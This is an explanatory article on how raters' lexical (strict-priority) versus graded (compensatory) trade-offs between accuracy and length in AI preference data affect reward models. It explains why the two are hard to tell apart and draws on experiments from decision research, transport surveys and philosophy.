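# Lexical and graded trade-offs between quality and quantity in human preference data for AI training

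## What do lexical and graded trade-offs mean in preference data?

Companies train AI chat systems partly on human judgments. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices, with their prompts and responses, into a preference dataset and use it to steer what the system writes. The two responses usually differ in several respects, called attributes. For example, one may contain a factual mistake while the other covers far less. The rater has to decide how much one attribute counts against another.

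Decision researchers distinguish two ways of settling a trade-off between attributes such as quality and quantity. In a lexical trade-off, the most important attribute decides, and the next one counts only in a tie, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when they share the first. In a graded trade-off, a large enough gain in one attribute makes up for a loss in another. These are also called "lexicographic" and "compensatory" trade-offs. A rater who puts accuracy strictly first and a rater who just cares a lot about accuracy can make the same choice on a given pair, but because developers have to turn raters' choices into numbers, learning from one can still be very different from learning from the other.

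### From a choice to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as described in Liu, Shi and Sun's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on good example answers. They then have it produce several responses to the same prompt and ask raters to compare them, since people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and adjusts the language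 model directly on the pairs, but still assumes that each response has a single hidden score.

A good deal of the information raters provide is lost before training. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF shows how much collection interfaces vary. Some let the rater declare a tie, while raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, so they had to favor one response. Almost everyone then trains only on pairs of responses, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

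A preference pair on its own doesn't record why one response was chosen. Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", a former president. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The second answer, which is correct and much longer, was chosen. Accuracy is the natural guess for the reason, but the pair alone doesn't show whether accuracy or length led to the choice.

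A choice also doesn't establish which response was better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters judge under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and that they may reward confident wrong answers. A rater who prioritizes accuracy is therefore prioritizing accuracy as they perceive it. If they miss an error, they can follow a strict accuracy-first rule faithfully and still choose the response that contains it.

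### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of response A to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater picks A over B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either response. If A leads by 1, the probability that the rater picks A is about 73 percent, and if A leads by 3, it is about 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. This loss is close to zero when the chosen response is far ahead and grows as it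 falls behind.

The formula assumes that each response to a prompt has one score, whatever the rater compares it with. It also assumes that only the difference between two scores matters, and that a wider difference makes the choice more predictable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fixed score among the model's limitations, along with its lack of any outcome for "equally good" and its requirement that preferences never form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). People's choices do sometimes form cycles, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains by different attributes dominating different comparisons.

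Liu and colleagues point out that the basic formula also assumes all raters share the same preference mechanism. If half of them put accuracy strictly first and half trade it against coverage, the formula treats their choices as if one slightly inconsistent person had made them all.

Even with these limitations, the formula is what Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, similarly credits it with giving a simple training objective rather than with capturing every source of variation in preferences. For trade-offs, the assumption of a single score is important because the rater's judgments of accuracy and coverage have to be combined into one number.

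### Quality, quantity and length

Quality here means how good a response's content is, mainly whether it is free from error. Quantity means how much content there is, either the number of useful points or, in studies that measured only length, the number of words.

Researchers on factual accuracy have a measure that separates the two fairly cleanly. They split a response into individual claims, check each one against a source such as web search results, and take the supported claims as a share of all the claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this share as precision:

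$$\text{Precision} = \frac{S}{S+N},$$

with $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones. An answer with a single correct fact and an answer with fifty correct facts and no mistakes both have a precision of 1, so the measure is blind to quantity.

A strict rule can rank two responses differently depending on whether it counts errors or measures their share of all claims. Suppose one response makes 10 claims with 1 error and another makes 20 claims with 2 errors. Their precision is identical, so a lexical rater who puts precision first moves on to quantity and picks the longer response, while a lexical rater who puts the number of errors first picks the shorter one. The running example below counts errors to keep the arithmetic simple.

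Length is a poor measure of useful content. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) measures a response's level of detail by its number of correct facts rather than by its length, because a system can lengthen a response by adding false claims. A system can also lengthen a response by repeating itself, which adds no information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), Hu, Song and colleagues pasted the same answer three times in a row, and GPT-4, judging in place of a human rater, chose the result less often than the original.

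Hu and colleagues divide what a judge values into "desirability", which covers correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the response. These roughly match quality and quantity, but Hu and colleagues use "quality" for the two combined. They assume that this combined value grows with the sum of the two parts, which is a graded rule because enough information can offset a lack of correctness.

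The two attributes do conflict in what AI systems write. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that the precision of generated biographies fell from about 94.5 percent at 100 words to 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at around 500. For long descriptions of facts, the fall was smaller, from 98.1 percent at 100 words to 96.9 percent at 500. These drops are modest, but a 500-word response makes many more claims than a 100-word one, so it can contain several more errors, and a rater comparing the two has a trade-off to make.

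### Three rules and one pair of responses

One response to a prompt (Response A) might have no errors and 3 useful points, while another (Response B) has one error and 8 useful points.

A lexical rater who puts quality first picks A. The rater compares errors, finds a difference and stops there, so B's extra points wouldn't matter even if there were 80 of them. Kohli and Jedidi (2007) state the rule for any number of attributes in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, a study of how consumers choose products. When attributes are ranked by importance, one option beats another if it is better on some attribute and the two are exactly equal on every higher-ranked attribute. Their example is a computer buyer who takes any Windows machine over any non-Windows machine, then the latest Intel processor among the Windows machines, and only afterwards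 looks at brand, memory and disk space. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) applies the same definition to machine learning, with an ordered list of reward functions in place of product features.

A lexical rater still considers quantity when two responses are equal in quality. If neither response contains an error, the rater prefers the one with more useful points, as a graded rater would.

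A graded rater puts both attributes on one scale. The simplest version subtracts a fixed cost for each error from the number of useful points:

$$\text{score} = \text{useful points} - c \times \text{errors}.$$

The exchange rate $c$ is the number of useful points that make up for one error. If $c$ is 4, A scores 3 and B scores 4, so the rater picks B. If $c$ is 6, A still scores 3 but B drops to 2, so the rater picks A. The two responses tie when $c$ is 5. Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009), in *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*, describe a noncompensatory rule as one under which no combination of less important considerations can outweigh a more important one, whereas a compensatory rule combines them all.

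Graded rules need not be simple subtractions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* uses F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of a desired number $K$ of supported facts that a response reaches, capped at 1. If each useful point counts as a supported claim and B's error as a ninth, unsupported one, then with $K = 3$, A scores 1.00 and B about 0.94. With $K = 8$, A falls to about 0.55 and B stays at 0.94. B now ranks above A without any change to an explicit penalty for errors, because how much an error counts depends on how much detail the user is assumed to want.

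Threshold priority falls between the lexical and graded rules. The first attribute decides if the options differ enough on it, and otherwise the second does. The psychologist Amos Tversky named this rule the lexicographic semiorder. In his example (*Intransitivity of Preferences*, 1969), an employer cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer therefore hires the applicant with the higher IQ score if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise hires the more experienced one. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) generalizes Tversky's model, in which the chooser goes through the criteria in order until one separates the options by more than a fixed amount.

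A rater of AI responses might have a threshold for the same reason, since a rater can mistake a correct claim for an error. A rater who disregards a difference of one error treats A and B as equal in quality and picks B for its 8 points. If the responses differed by two errors, the same rater would pick the one with fewer errors, however short. A rater whose threshold is below one error makes the same choices here as a lexical rater.

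| Rule | Response A: no errors, 3 points | Response B: one error, 8 points | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical, quality first | No errors | One error | A |
| Graded, an error costs 4 points | 3 | 4 | B |
| Graded, an error costs 6 points | 3 | 2 | A |
| Threshold, a one-error difference doesn't count | 3 points | 8 points | B |

A dataset that records only "A chosen, B rejected" therefore can't show which rule the rater used. The choice fits both a strict priority for accuracy and any graded rule of this form with an error penalty above 5 points. Choosing B would have been more informative, since a lexical rater who noticed the error would not have chosen it.

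### Why the difference matters for training

The graded rater, who counts an error as a loss of 4 useful points, could be shown many pairs like A and B, each with a different gap in useful points. The rater would pick the error-free response when the other leads by fewer than 4 points and switch when the lead is larger. This switching point is the exchange rate between errors and useful points, and a reward model can learn it from the rater's choices. The lexical rater has no exchange rate to learn, because no lead in useful points would make that rater switch.

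A reward model implies an exchange rate between errors and useful points, whether or not any rater had one in mind. Adding an error to a response changes its score by some amount, adding a useful point changes it by another, and the exchange rate is the ratio of the two changes. In the simplest kind of reward model, a weighted sum of features, this is the ratio of two weights.

Such a model can even reproduce the lexical rater's choices without a single mistake, provided the attributes come in separate steps, as counts do. Kohli and Jedidi prove that a weighted sum matches a lexical rule exactly when the smallest possible step on each attribute outweighs the largest possible combined difference on all the less important ones. Say that every response in a dataset has between 0 and 20 useful points. An error cost of 21 points then reproduces every lexical choice. So does a cost of 50, and so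 does a cost of 5,000. The rater's choices rule out none of them, which is why Kohli and Jedidi caution against reading the fitted weights as measures of how much each attribute is worth. (With attributes that vary continuously, no single score can represent a lexical rule at all.)

The two error penalties start to give different rankings once training produces responses unlike those in the dataset. Suppose the language model writes a response with one error and 60 useful points, while response A has no errors and 3 useful points. The longer response scores 39 and beats A if the penalty is 21 per error, but loses if the penalty is 5,000. The lexical rater would pick A. A reward model with a penalty of 21 matched that rater's choice on every pair in the dataset, but here it would push the language model towards the longer response and its error.

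## How can a strict priority be told from a heavy weight?

A study only shows how raters choose within the range of pairs it includes. For example, if no pair differs by more than 8 useful points, any penalty above 8 points per error reproduces a lexical rater's choices. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because a strict priority and all of these penalties predict the same choices.

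### The same problem in transport surveys

Transport researchers often ask people to choose between two imaginary trips that differ in price, travel time and comfort, and use the choices to estimate how much money a saved minute is worth. Some respondents always choose the fastest trip, or always the cheapest, so their choices don't show how they would trade time for money. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, examined three such surveys of Norwegian travelers. They counted respondents as answering lexicographically if they chose the trip that was best on the same attribute in all six or nine choices in a sequence. Between about a fifth and two fifths of respondents did so, depending on the survey.

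A respondent who always chooses the option that is better on one attribute might have a strict priority, or might be using a shortcut to save effort. The respondent might also weight that attribute heavily, in a survey where the other attributes vary too little to make up for it. Economists describe a heavy weight as a "steep indifference curve", meaning that only a very large gain on another attribute makes up for a small loss on the heavily weighted one.

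The surveys mostly set each attribute at the level of the respondent's usual trip, or 25 percent above or below it. A hypothetical commuter whose usual trip lasts 30 minutes and costs €2 would be offered trips of 22.5, 30 or 37.5 minutes at €1.50, €2 or €2.50. The smallest difference in time is 7.5 minutes and the largest difference in price is €1, so anyone who values time at more than €8 an hour always takes the faster trip. A commuter who values it at €10 an hour would accept a trip 7.5 minutes slower to save more than €1.25, but the survey never offers a saving that large.

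Killi and colleagues conclude that heavy weights and narrow ranges were the main cause of the lexicographic answers. Among car commuters, 77 percent of these answers came from people who had called the difference between the best and worst level of that attribute "very important", compared with 42 percent among the other respondents. Commuters with higher incomes were also more likely to always choose the fastest trip. These findings are fair evidence that respondents weren't taking shortcuts to save effort, but they do little to distinguish a heavy weight from a strict priority, since a commuter with a strict priority for speed would also call speed very important. Only 36 percent of the car commuters who answered lexicographically said that a single attribute had decided their choices, which is stronger evidence for heavy weights, although people aren't always good at reporting how they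 chose.

The researchers could have separated the two explanations only by giving different groups of respondents different ranges, and they acknowledge that none of their surveys did this. They also warn that wider ranges can make the choices harder and the answers less consistent.

### Looking for a switching point

For AI responses, a researcher could run the missing test by holding the quality gap fixed and making the quantity gap very large:

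1. Write a response with no errors and 3 useful points (Response A). Then write six versions of a longer response with one error (Response B), which lead A by 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 useful points.
2. Have the same rater judge all six pairs in mixed order, with unrelated pairs in between.
3. Run the series again with two errors in B instead of one.
4. Repeat both series on other prompts, with new texts that have the same numbers of errors and useful points, and swap the positions of A and B.
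5. For each rater, look for a lead at which the choice changes from A to B.

Five invented raters who never make a slip would choose as follows.

| Rater | B has one error | B has two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical, quality first | Always A | Always A |
| Threshold, quality first, ignores a one-error difference | Always B | Always A |
| Threshold, quantity first, ignores leads under 12 points | Switches to B between 8 and 16 | Switches to B between 8 and 16 |
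| Graded, an error costs 12 points | Switches to B between 8 and 16 | Switches to B between 16 and 32 |
| Graded, an error costs 100 points | Always A | Always A |

A switching point rules out both quality-first rules that aren't graded. Under either rule, a large enough quality gap decides the choice whatever the lead, and if the gap is too small, the rater always chooses B. But a switching point in the one-error series alone doesn't establish a graded rule, because a rater who puts quantity first but ignores small leads has one too. The two-error series distinguishes these raters, because the graded rater now needs about twice the lead to switch, while the quantity-first rater switches at the same lead as before.

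The rater who subtracts 100 points for each error gives the same answers as the lexical rater, so the test can refute a strict priority but can't prove one. If a rater never switches, the researcher learns that one error outweighs at least 64 useful points for that rater, and has to widen the range to learn more.

Even an unlimited range might not be enough, because extra points may be worth less and less. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence of this from people choosing between products on the basis of experts' numerical ratings. In some pairs, one product had a one-step advantage low on the rating scale and the other had a one-step advantage high on it. Participants chose the product with the low-scale advantage 58 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected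 if position on the scale made no difference. If extra points are worth less and less, the same differences should also count for less when all the ratings are higher, but the evidence for this was weak (a fall from 77 to 75 percent).

A rater might think that no response is worth more than 10 useful points, however many it contains. If response A has 3, B's effective lead can never exceed 7. A rater who deducts 8 points for an error in B will therefore pick A however many useful points B contains, although their rule is graded. Shrinking the quality gap distinguishes this rater from a lexical one. If B's only mistake is a slightly wrong date, for which the graded rater deducts 2 points, they will switch to B once it leads by more than 2, whereas a lexical rater who noticed the wrong date would still pick A.

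Missed errors can make a strict priority look like a heavy weight. One error is harder to find among 67 useful points than among 5, so a strictly lexical rater may overlook it more often as B gets longer. Their choices would drift towards B as its lead grows, and the data would appear to show a switching point. A researcher can guard against this by marking the error in the text, or by asking raters afterwards which errors they saw and analyzing only the pairs in which they noticed the error.

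### Why the pairs need repeating

People don't always make the same choice when they see the same pair twice. Birnbaum and LaCroix (2008), in *Dimension integration*, use repeats to estimate how often this happens. They assume that a person has a true preference on each pair and reports the opposite with some probability $e$, independently each time. A reversal between two showings then requires exactly one slip, so

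$$P(\text{reversal}) = 2e(1-e).$$

If 32 percent of the repeated choices reverse, the error rate $e$ is 0.2, because $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. In one study of choices between gambles, the estimated error rates ranged from about 4 to 18 percent, depending on the pair.

At rates like these, requiring every choice to fit the rule can exclude raters who are in fact lexical. A lexical rater with a 10 percent error rate has a 53 percent chance of making no slips over six pairs, and a 28 percent chance over twelve. A better test is whether the exceptions cluster at large leads. A graded rater's choices of B should do so, while slips by a lexical rater who sees the errors should be scattered across small and large leads.

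### Birnbaum's tests

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum designed three tests that don't require knowing anyone's thresholds or exchange rates. Each checks something that must hold if people use a lexicographic semiorder (the formal name for threshold priority), whatever their thresholds. In *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making* (2010), he applied the tests to choices between gambles, each described as an urn of 100 tickets with prizes printed on them.

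Priority dominance means that once the most important attribute has decided a choice, no change in the others can reverse it. In one of Birnbaum's pairs, the risky urn has 10 tickets for $100 and 90 for nothing, and the safe urn has 10 tickets for $98 and 90 for $20. In another, the risky urn has 99 tickets for $100 and one for nothing, and the safe urn has 10 tickets for $22 and 90 for $20. In both pairs, the lowest prize is $0 in the risky urn and $20 in the safe urn. Someone who chose the safe urn in the first pair because they put the lowest prize first should therefore choose it again in the second.

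After correcting for slips, Birnbaum estimated that 93 percent of the 238 students truly preferred the safe urn in the first pair, and only 10 percent did in the second. He ran similar pairs for the probability of winning and for the highest prize, since different people might put different attributes first. Of the 119 students who gave the same eight answers in both rounds, 96 matched the predictions of a trade-off model with settings he had fixed in advance. Only 15 matched any of the 480 lexicographic variants he checked.

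The switching-point design tests for priority dominance in raters who put quality first. To test for it in raters who put quantity first, a researcher would hold B's lead in useful points fixed and add errors to B until it lost.

Attribute integration occurs when two changes together reverse a choice that neither would reverse alone. Birnbaum and LaCroix offered 260 participants a choice between a sure $50 and a coin flip. When the flip paid $60 or nothing, 88 percent took the sure money. Raising only the lower prize to $30, or only the higher prize to $95, reduced this to 72 percent. Raising both reduced it to 27 percent.

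For AI responses, the two changes could be removing an error from response B and adding useful points to it. Response A again has no errors and 3 useful points.

| Response B | Lexical, quality first | Threshold, quality first, ignores one error | Threshold, quantity first, ignores leads under 10 | Graded, an error costs 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 errors, 8 points | A | A | A | A |
| 1 error, 8 points | A | B | A | A |
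| 2 errors, 14 points | A | A | B | A |
| 1 error, 14 points | A | B | B | B |

Of these raters, only the graded one picks A three times and then B. No other setting of the thresholds produces this pattern either, as long as any difference on the last attribute is enough to settle the choice. But not every graded rater shows the pattern. One with an error cost of 4 would already pick B in the second row, and with these numbers the test works only for error costs between 5.5 and 11. Birnbaum addressed this by using a trade-off model to choose prizes at which he expected the pattern to appear. A researcher working with raters would need a pilot study to roughly estimate their exchange rates.

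Attribute interaction occurs when making the same change to both options reverses a choice. A rater who compares one attribute at a time should ignore anything the options have in common. Birnbaum had 153 students choose between an urn with prizes of $95 and $5 and a safer one with prizes of $55 and $20. The chance of the higher prize was the same in both urns. As he raised that chance from 1 to 99 percent, the share who chose the safer urn fell from 83 to 17 percent.

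A researcher could also insert the same five errors into both responses. If the rater then switched to B despite its one additional error, this would be evidence against both a strict priority and a fixed threshold. It would also be evidence against the simplest graded rule, which subtracts a fixed penalty for each error, because the shared errors lower both scores equally. A graded rule based on the share of correct claims could explain the switch. If the rater didn't switch, the result would fit both a strict priority and a fixed penalty per error, so it wouldn't distinguish between them.

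Together, the results are strong evidence against lexicographic rules for small gambles, but it is less clear how far they apply to raters. The students could take in a gamble's few numbers at a glance, while a rater has to find the errors and useful points in a page of text before weighing them. That extra work could lead raters to take shortcuts that the students didn't need.

### Comparing fitted rules

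Analysts often fit several rules to the same choices and see which predicts them best. They usually compare take-the-best, which is a lexical rule, with a weighted sum. In take-the-best, a person checks cues from most to least reliable and chooses as soon as one favors an option. In a weighted sum, every cue counts in proportion to its weight.

Suppose four experts have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The most reliable expert recommends product A, and the other three recommend product B. Take-the-best gives A, while the weighted sum gives B because $0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1$ is more than 0.9.

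These two rules are different settings of one formula. AutoCog, the automated research system built by Jagadish and colleagues, uses language models to propose theories, design experiments and collect choices from people online. For yes-or-no recommendations like these, it arrived at a weighted sum in which the reliabilities are raised to a power that can differ from person to person. A power of 0 makes all the experts count equally, a power of 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum, and a large power gives take-the-best. In the example, B scores higher at a power of 4 (0.78 to 0.66), but A scores slightly higher at a power of 5 (0.59 to 0.57).

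On an older dataset that the system hadn't used, this formula predicted choices better than either rule alone. Its mean squared error was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for the ordinary weighted sum and 0.076 for take-the-best. But with yes-or-no cues, the formula produces exactly the same choices as take-the-best when the power is high enough, which is Kohli and Jedidi's result again. A good fit at a high power therefore doesn't show that someone has a strict priority.

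A single rater might judge the six one-error pairs twice and pick B three times, once at a lead of 32 points and both times at 64. Under a lexical rule, all three choices of B are slips. With the best-fitting slip rate of 3 in 12, the probability of these twelve choices is about 0.0012. Under a graded rule that switches to B between leads of 16 and 32, only one choice is a slip, and the probability is about 0.032, which is 27 times as high. The graded rule would fit somewhat better even by luck because its switching point is adjustable. The Akaike information criterion, a standard correction for this, reduces its advantage to about 10 to 1. If the three choices of B had come at leads of 2, 8 and 32, no switching point would have explained them better than slips do.

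Noise makes the right rule harder to recover. Jagadish and colleagues simulated people who followed a known rule, then replaced some of the simulated choices with coin flips. They used a language model to score, from 0 to 1, how closely the system's theories resembled the true rule. The average score was 0.70 without noise, 0.60 when they replaced half the choices, and 0.53 when they replaced three quarters.

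A wide range helps here too, because noisy lexical and noisy graded raters behave differently at large leads. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* gives a lexical model with both noise and thresholds. If A is ahead of B by $\Delta$ on the first attribute, the probability that the rater finds A significantly better on it is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\Delta-\varepsilon)}},$$

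where $\varepsilon$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ is the rater's consistency. The second attribute matters only when the rater sees no significant difference on the first, so the probability of choosing A can never fall below this value. Take $\alpha = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, and let each error count as one unit. The floor is then 50 percent when B has one error and 95 percent when it has two, however far B leads in useful points. In the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed cost per error, there is no floor, and the probability of choosing A keeps falling towards zero as B's lead grows. Over a narrow range of leads, the two curves can look much the same. (A graded rater with sharply diminishing returns also has a floor, which is another reason to vary the size of the quality gap.)

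Pooling choices across people can also hide strict priorities. If raters are all strictly lexical but have different priorities, their combined choices can look graded. Jagadish and colleagues mostly scored their theories on the share of participants who chose each option, and a rule that predicts this share well may not describe any one participant.

A well-designed experiment can sometimes rule out such a mixture even from group percentages. In the coin-flip experiment, each change on its own moved 16 percent of participants away from the sure $50. If everyone followed some lexicographic rule, the two changes together could have moved only those who would move for one of them alone, at most 32 percent. At least 56 percent should then have kept the sure $50, but only 27 percent did.

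### What ordinary preference data lack

A preference dataset in its basic form, with prompts, pairs of responses and choices, doesn't allow any of these tests.

Nobody has controlled the attributes of the responses, which come from language models, so a pair that differs in errors and useful points usually differs in tone, layout and wording too. Someone would also have to count the errors and useful points afterwards. Even then, the dataset might contain few pairs in which one response has a single error but 60 more useful points than the other, and such pairs are needed to tell a strict priority from a heavy weight.

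Collecting one judgment per pair covers many prompts efficiently, but analysts then can't estimate how often raters choose by mistake. If a rater who normally puts accuracy first picks the response with the error, an analyst can't tell whether the rater valued its extra content more or clicked the wrong button.

The data also need to show which rater made each choice. Otherwise, an analyst can't order one person's choices by increasing lead and look for a switching point. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* uses counts of how often one option beat another. It notes that conflicting choices may come from one inconsistent person or from several people who disagree, and the counts alone don't distinguish these cases.

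Researchers can collect data that fill these gaps with conjoint analysis, a method from market research in which the researcher sets the level of every attribute and participants choose between the resulting options. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) presents a free survey platform that has a language model write a text for each combination of attributes. The platform saves the attribute levels and prompts along with the choices.

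It would need changes for this purpose. It allows at most four levels per attribute, which gives only three different leads over a fixed Response A, and its texts are typically three to five sentences long, too short for 60 useful points. Brauner's demonstration used images of care robots, so it doesn't show how reliably a language model can write a text with exactly one error and 35 useful points. A researcher would have to check each text by hand.

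The full design is also a lot of work for raters. Six leads, two error counts and four repeats make 48 judgments per rater, many of them on long texts. The transport surveys had only 18 to 30 choices between trips described in a few lines, and about 10 percent of respondents still didn't finish. A researcher could collect fewer judgments by starting at a lead of 16 and moving up or down depending on the rater's answer, but an early mistake by the rater would then put the remaining pairs in the wrong part of the range.

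## How do people trade quality against quantity outside AI?

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that people who have experienced both of two pleasures should judge between them. He counts a pleasure as more desirable if all or almost all of these judges clearly prefer it. He counts it as higher in quality if they prefer it even when it brings more discontent, and "would not resign it for any quantity of the other pleasure".

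Mill's judges compare two things and pick one, as raters do. His first condition requires only that they prefer one pleasure to the other. His second condition tests for a lexical preference, because anyone who traded the two at a fixed rate would give up the higher pleasure for enough of the lower.

The main objection is that the judges may only be reporting a high exchange rate. Mill's wording allows this, because he limits the quantity on offer to what the judges' "nature is capable of". Suppose a judge would have to give up 10,000 hours of music over a lifetime and could get at most 400,000 hours of card games in return. If this judge values an hour of music as much as 50 hours of cards, the music is worth 500,000 hours of cards, more than anyone could offer. The judge passes Mill's test with an exchange rate of 50 to 1. This is the finite-range problem from the transport surveys, except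 that nobody can widen the range, because a life has only so many hours. Asking about a single hour of music would reveal the rate, since this judge would give it up for 51 hours of cards.

Mill also wanted the judges to set aside any feeling that they ought to prefer one of the pleasures. That may be hard, because experiments suggest that people often pick the option that is easier to defend, even when they value both equally.

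### Choosing between equals

Most theories of choice in the early 1970s implied that people pick at random between two options of equal value. Slovic (1974), in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, tested this by having people make the options equal first. He gave 41 students the batting averages and home runs of two baseball players, left out one of the four numbers, and asked for the value that would make the players equally good. The students ranked the same two players among others three weeks later, and again a week after that. If they had ranked them at random, about 10 of the 41 would have put the player with the better batting average higher both times. In fact 22 did, and only 6 favored the home-run hitter both times. (In a pilot study, 12 of 14 people had called batting average the more important of the two.)

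In a second experiment, 101 students chose between options in ten kinds of pairs and rated how important each attribute was. In 78 percent of their choices, they took the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important. Two of these kinds of pairs came close to a trade-off between quality and quantity. The figure was 79 percent for typists who differed in speed and accuracy, and 77 percent for readers who differed in speed and comprehension.

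But people may have underweighted the important attribute when they matched the options by filling in the missing number. If so, the option that was better on that attribute really was worth more to them. Slovic tried to avoid this problem by dropping the numbers. He asked 11 people who were typists or relied on typists at work to imagine that one typist was faster, another's work looked better, and these advantages exactly cancelled out. Ten picked the typist whose work looked better.

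He then interviewed six more typists and corrected them whenever they tried to explain the tie away. One refused to choose and suggested flipping a coin, and the other five chose quality. One of these five agreed that quality was too important for speed to offset. But when the interviewer described a modest difference in quality and a considerable difference in speed, the same typist agreed that speed could make up for it. This typist apparently gave quality a lot of weight but not strict priority.

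The students in the first two experiments must have had some exchange rate in mind, because they had used it to fill in the missing number, but they still mostly chose the option that was better on the more important attribute. A preference dataset full of near-ties could therefore make raters seem to put accuracy strictly first, even if they all used graded rules. Slovic didn't test pairs in which one option was far ahead on the less important attribute, where a tie-breaking habit and a strict priority lead to different choices. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* cites Slovic's research as evidence that people reason lexicographically, but that seems too strong a conclusion to draw from these experiments.

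Slovic thought that people look for a choice they can easily justify, and that this might affect choices between unequal options too. His example is Zero Defects, a program that more than 12,000 firms adopted to get employees to do each job right the first time. Many of the firms found that they couldn't keep quality as a primary goal, because productivity fell, they missed deadlines, and they scrapped more goods. A high percentage dropped the program. This is a case study rather than an experiment, but it fits the interview, because the firms readily endorsed putting quality first until they saw how much it reduced quantity.

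### Lotteries without trade-offs

Economists usually assume that people choose between lotteries by weighing each prize by its probability. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic* (2006), proposed that people don't weigh anything. They go through up to three steps and stop at the first one that settles the choice:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by more than a tenth of the largest prize in either lottery, take the lottery with the better worst outcome.
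2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes. If these differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the lottery whose worst outcome is less likely.
3. Otherwise, take the lottery with the larger top prize.

This is a version of threshold priority with the order and the thresholds fixed in advance, so it gives a definite prediction for any pair. Suppose a risky lottery pays €70 or €20, and a safer one pays €47 or €30. The worst outcomes differ by €10, which is more than a tenth of €70, so the heuristic predicts that everyone will take the safer lottery, however likely the €70 is. If the top prize is €140 instead, €10 is less than a tenth of it, and the heuristic predicts that people will go on to compare the probabilities. Brandstätter and colleagues report that the heuristic predicts several familiar patterns, including that the same people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

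Fiedler (2010), in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, gave each of 50 students 32 pairs much like these, presented as imaginary bets on horses. The worst outcomes differed by a seventh of the top prize in half of the pairs and by a fourteenth in the other half. Under the heuristic, the students should always have taken the safer lottery when the difference was a seventh and the riskier one when it was a fourteenth. They took the riskier lottery 73 percent of the time in the first case and 83 percent in the second.

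Probabilities also influenced the students when the heuristic implies that they shouldn't have. In the first half, the worst outcomes alone should have determined their choices, but the share who chose the riskier lottery rose from 61 to 88 percent as its advantage in probability rose from 5 to 40 percentage points. Overall, the heuristic predicted 53 percent of the choices, barely better than chance. The students agreed with one another fairly well about which risks to take, so they weren't answering carelessly.

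Brandstätter and colleagues hold that the heuristic works only when the two lotteries have similar expected values and the choice is therefore hard. This restriction is reasonable and fits Slovic's results. But Fiedler also analyzed those pairs separately, and the heuristic still predicted only 53 percent of the choices.

A second criticism concerns what people look at while they decide. Someone who weighs a prize by its probability needs to look back and forth between the two, while someone who compares worst outcomes across lotteries does not. Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, found that people often looked back and forth in this way. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *Postscript*, replied that only 3 of 28 tests had gone significantly against the heuristic, but they accepted that this test was more important than the others.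 These findings and Birnbaum's tests, which also went against lexicographic rules, are fairly strong evidence that people make trade-offs when choosing between simple lotteries.

### Shoppers and travelers

Lexical rules do better for products with many features, although the results are mixed. Yee and colleagues (2007) found that, for most participants, a lexical rule predicted new choices among smartphones at least as well as a weighted sum. Dieckmann and colleagues found that a weighted sum predicted better overall, but that a lexical rule did better for a considerable minority. The lexical rule was more accurate when people ranked the products than when they rated them one by one. These results suggest that shoppers differ in how they choose, but a good fit doesn't establish that a shopper gives one feature strict priority over the others.

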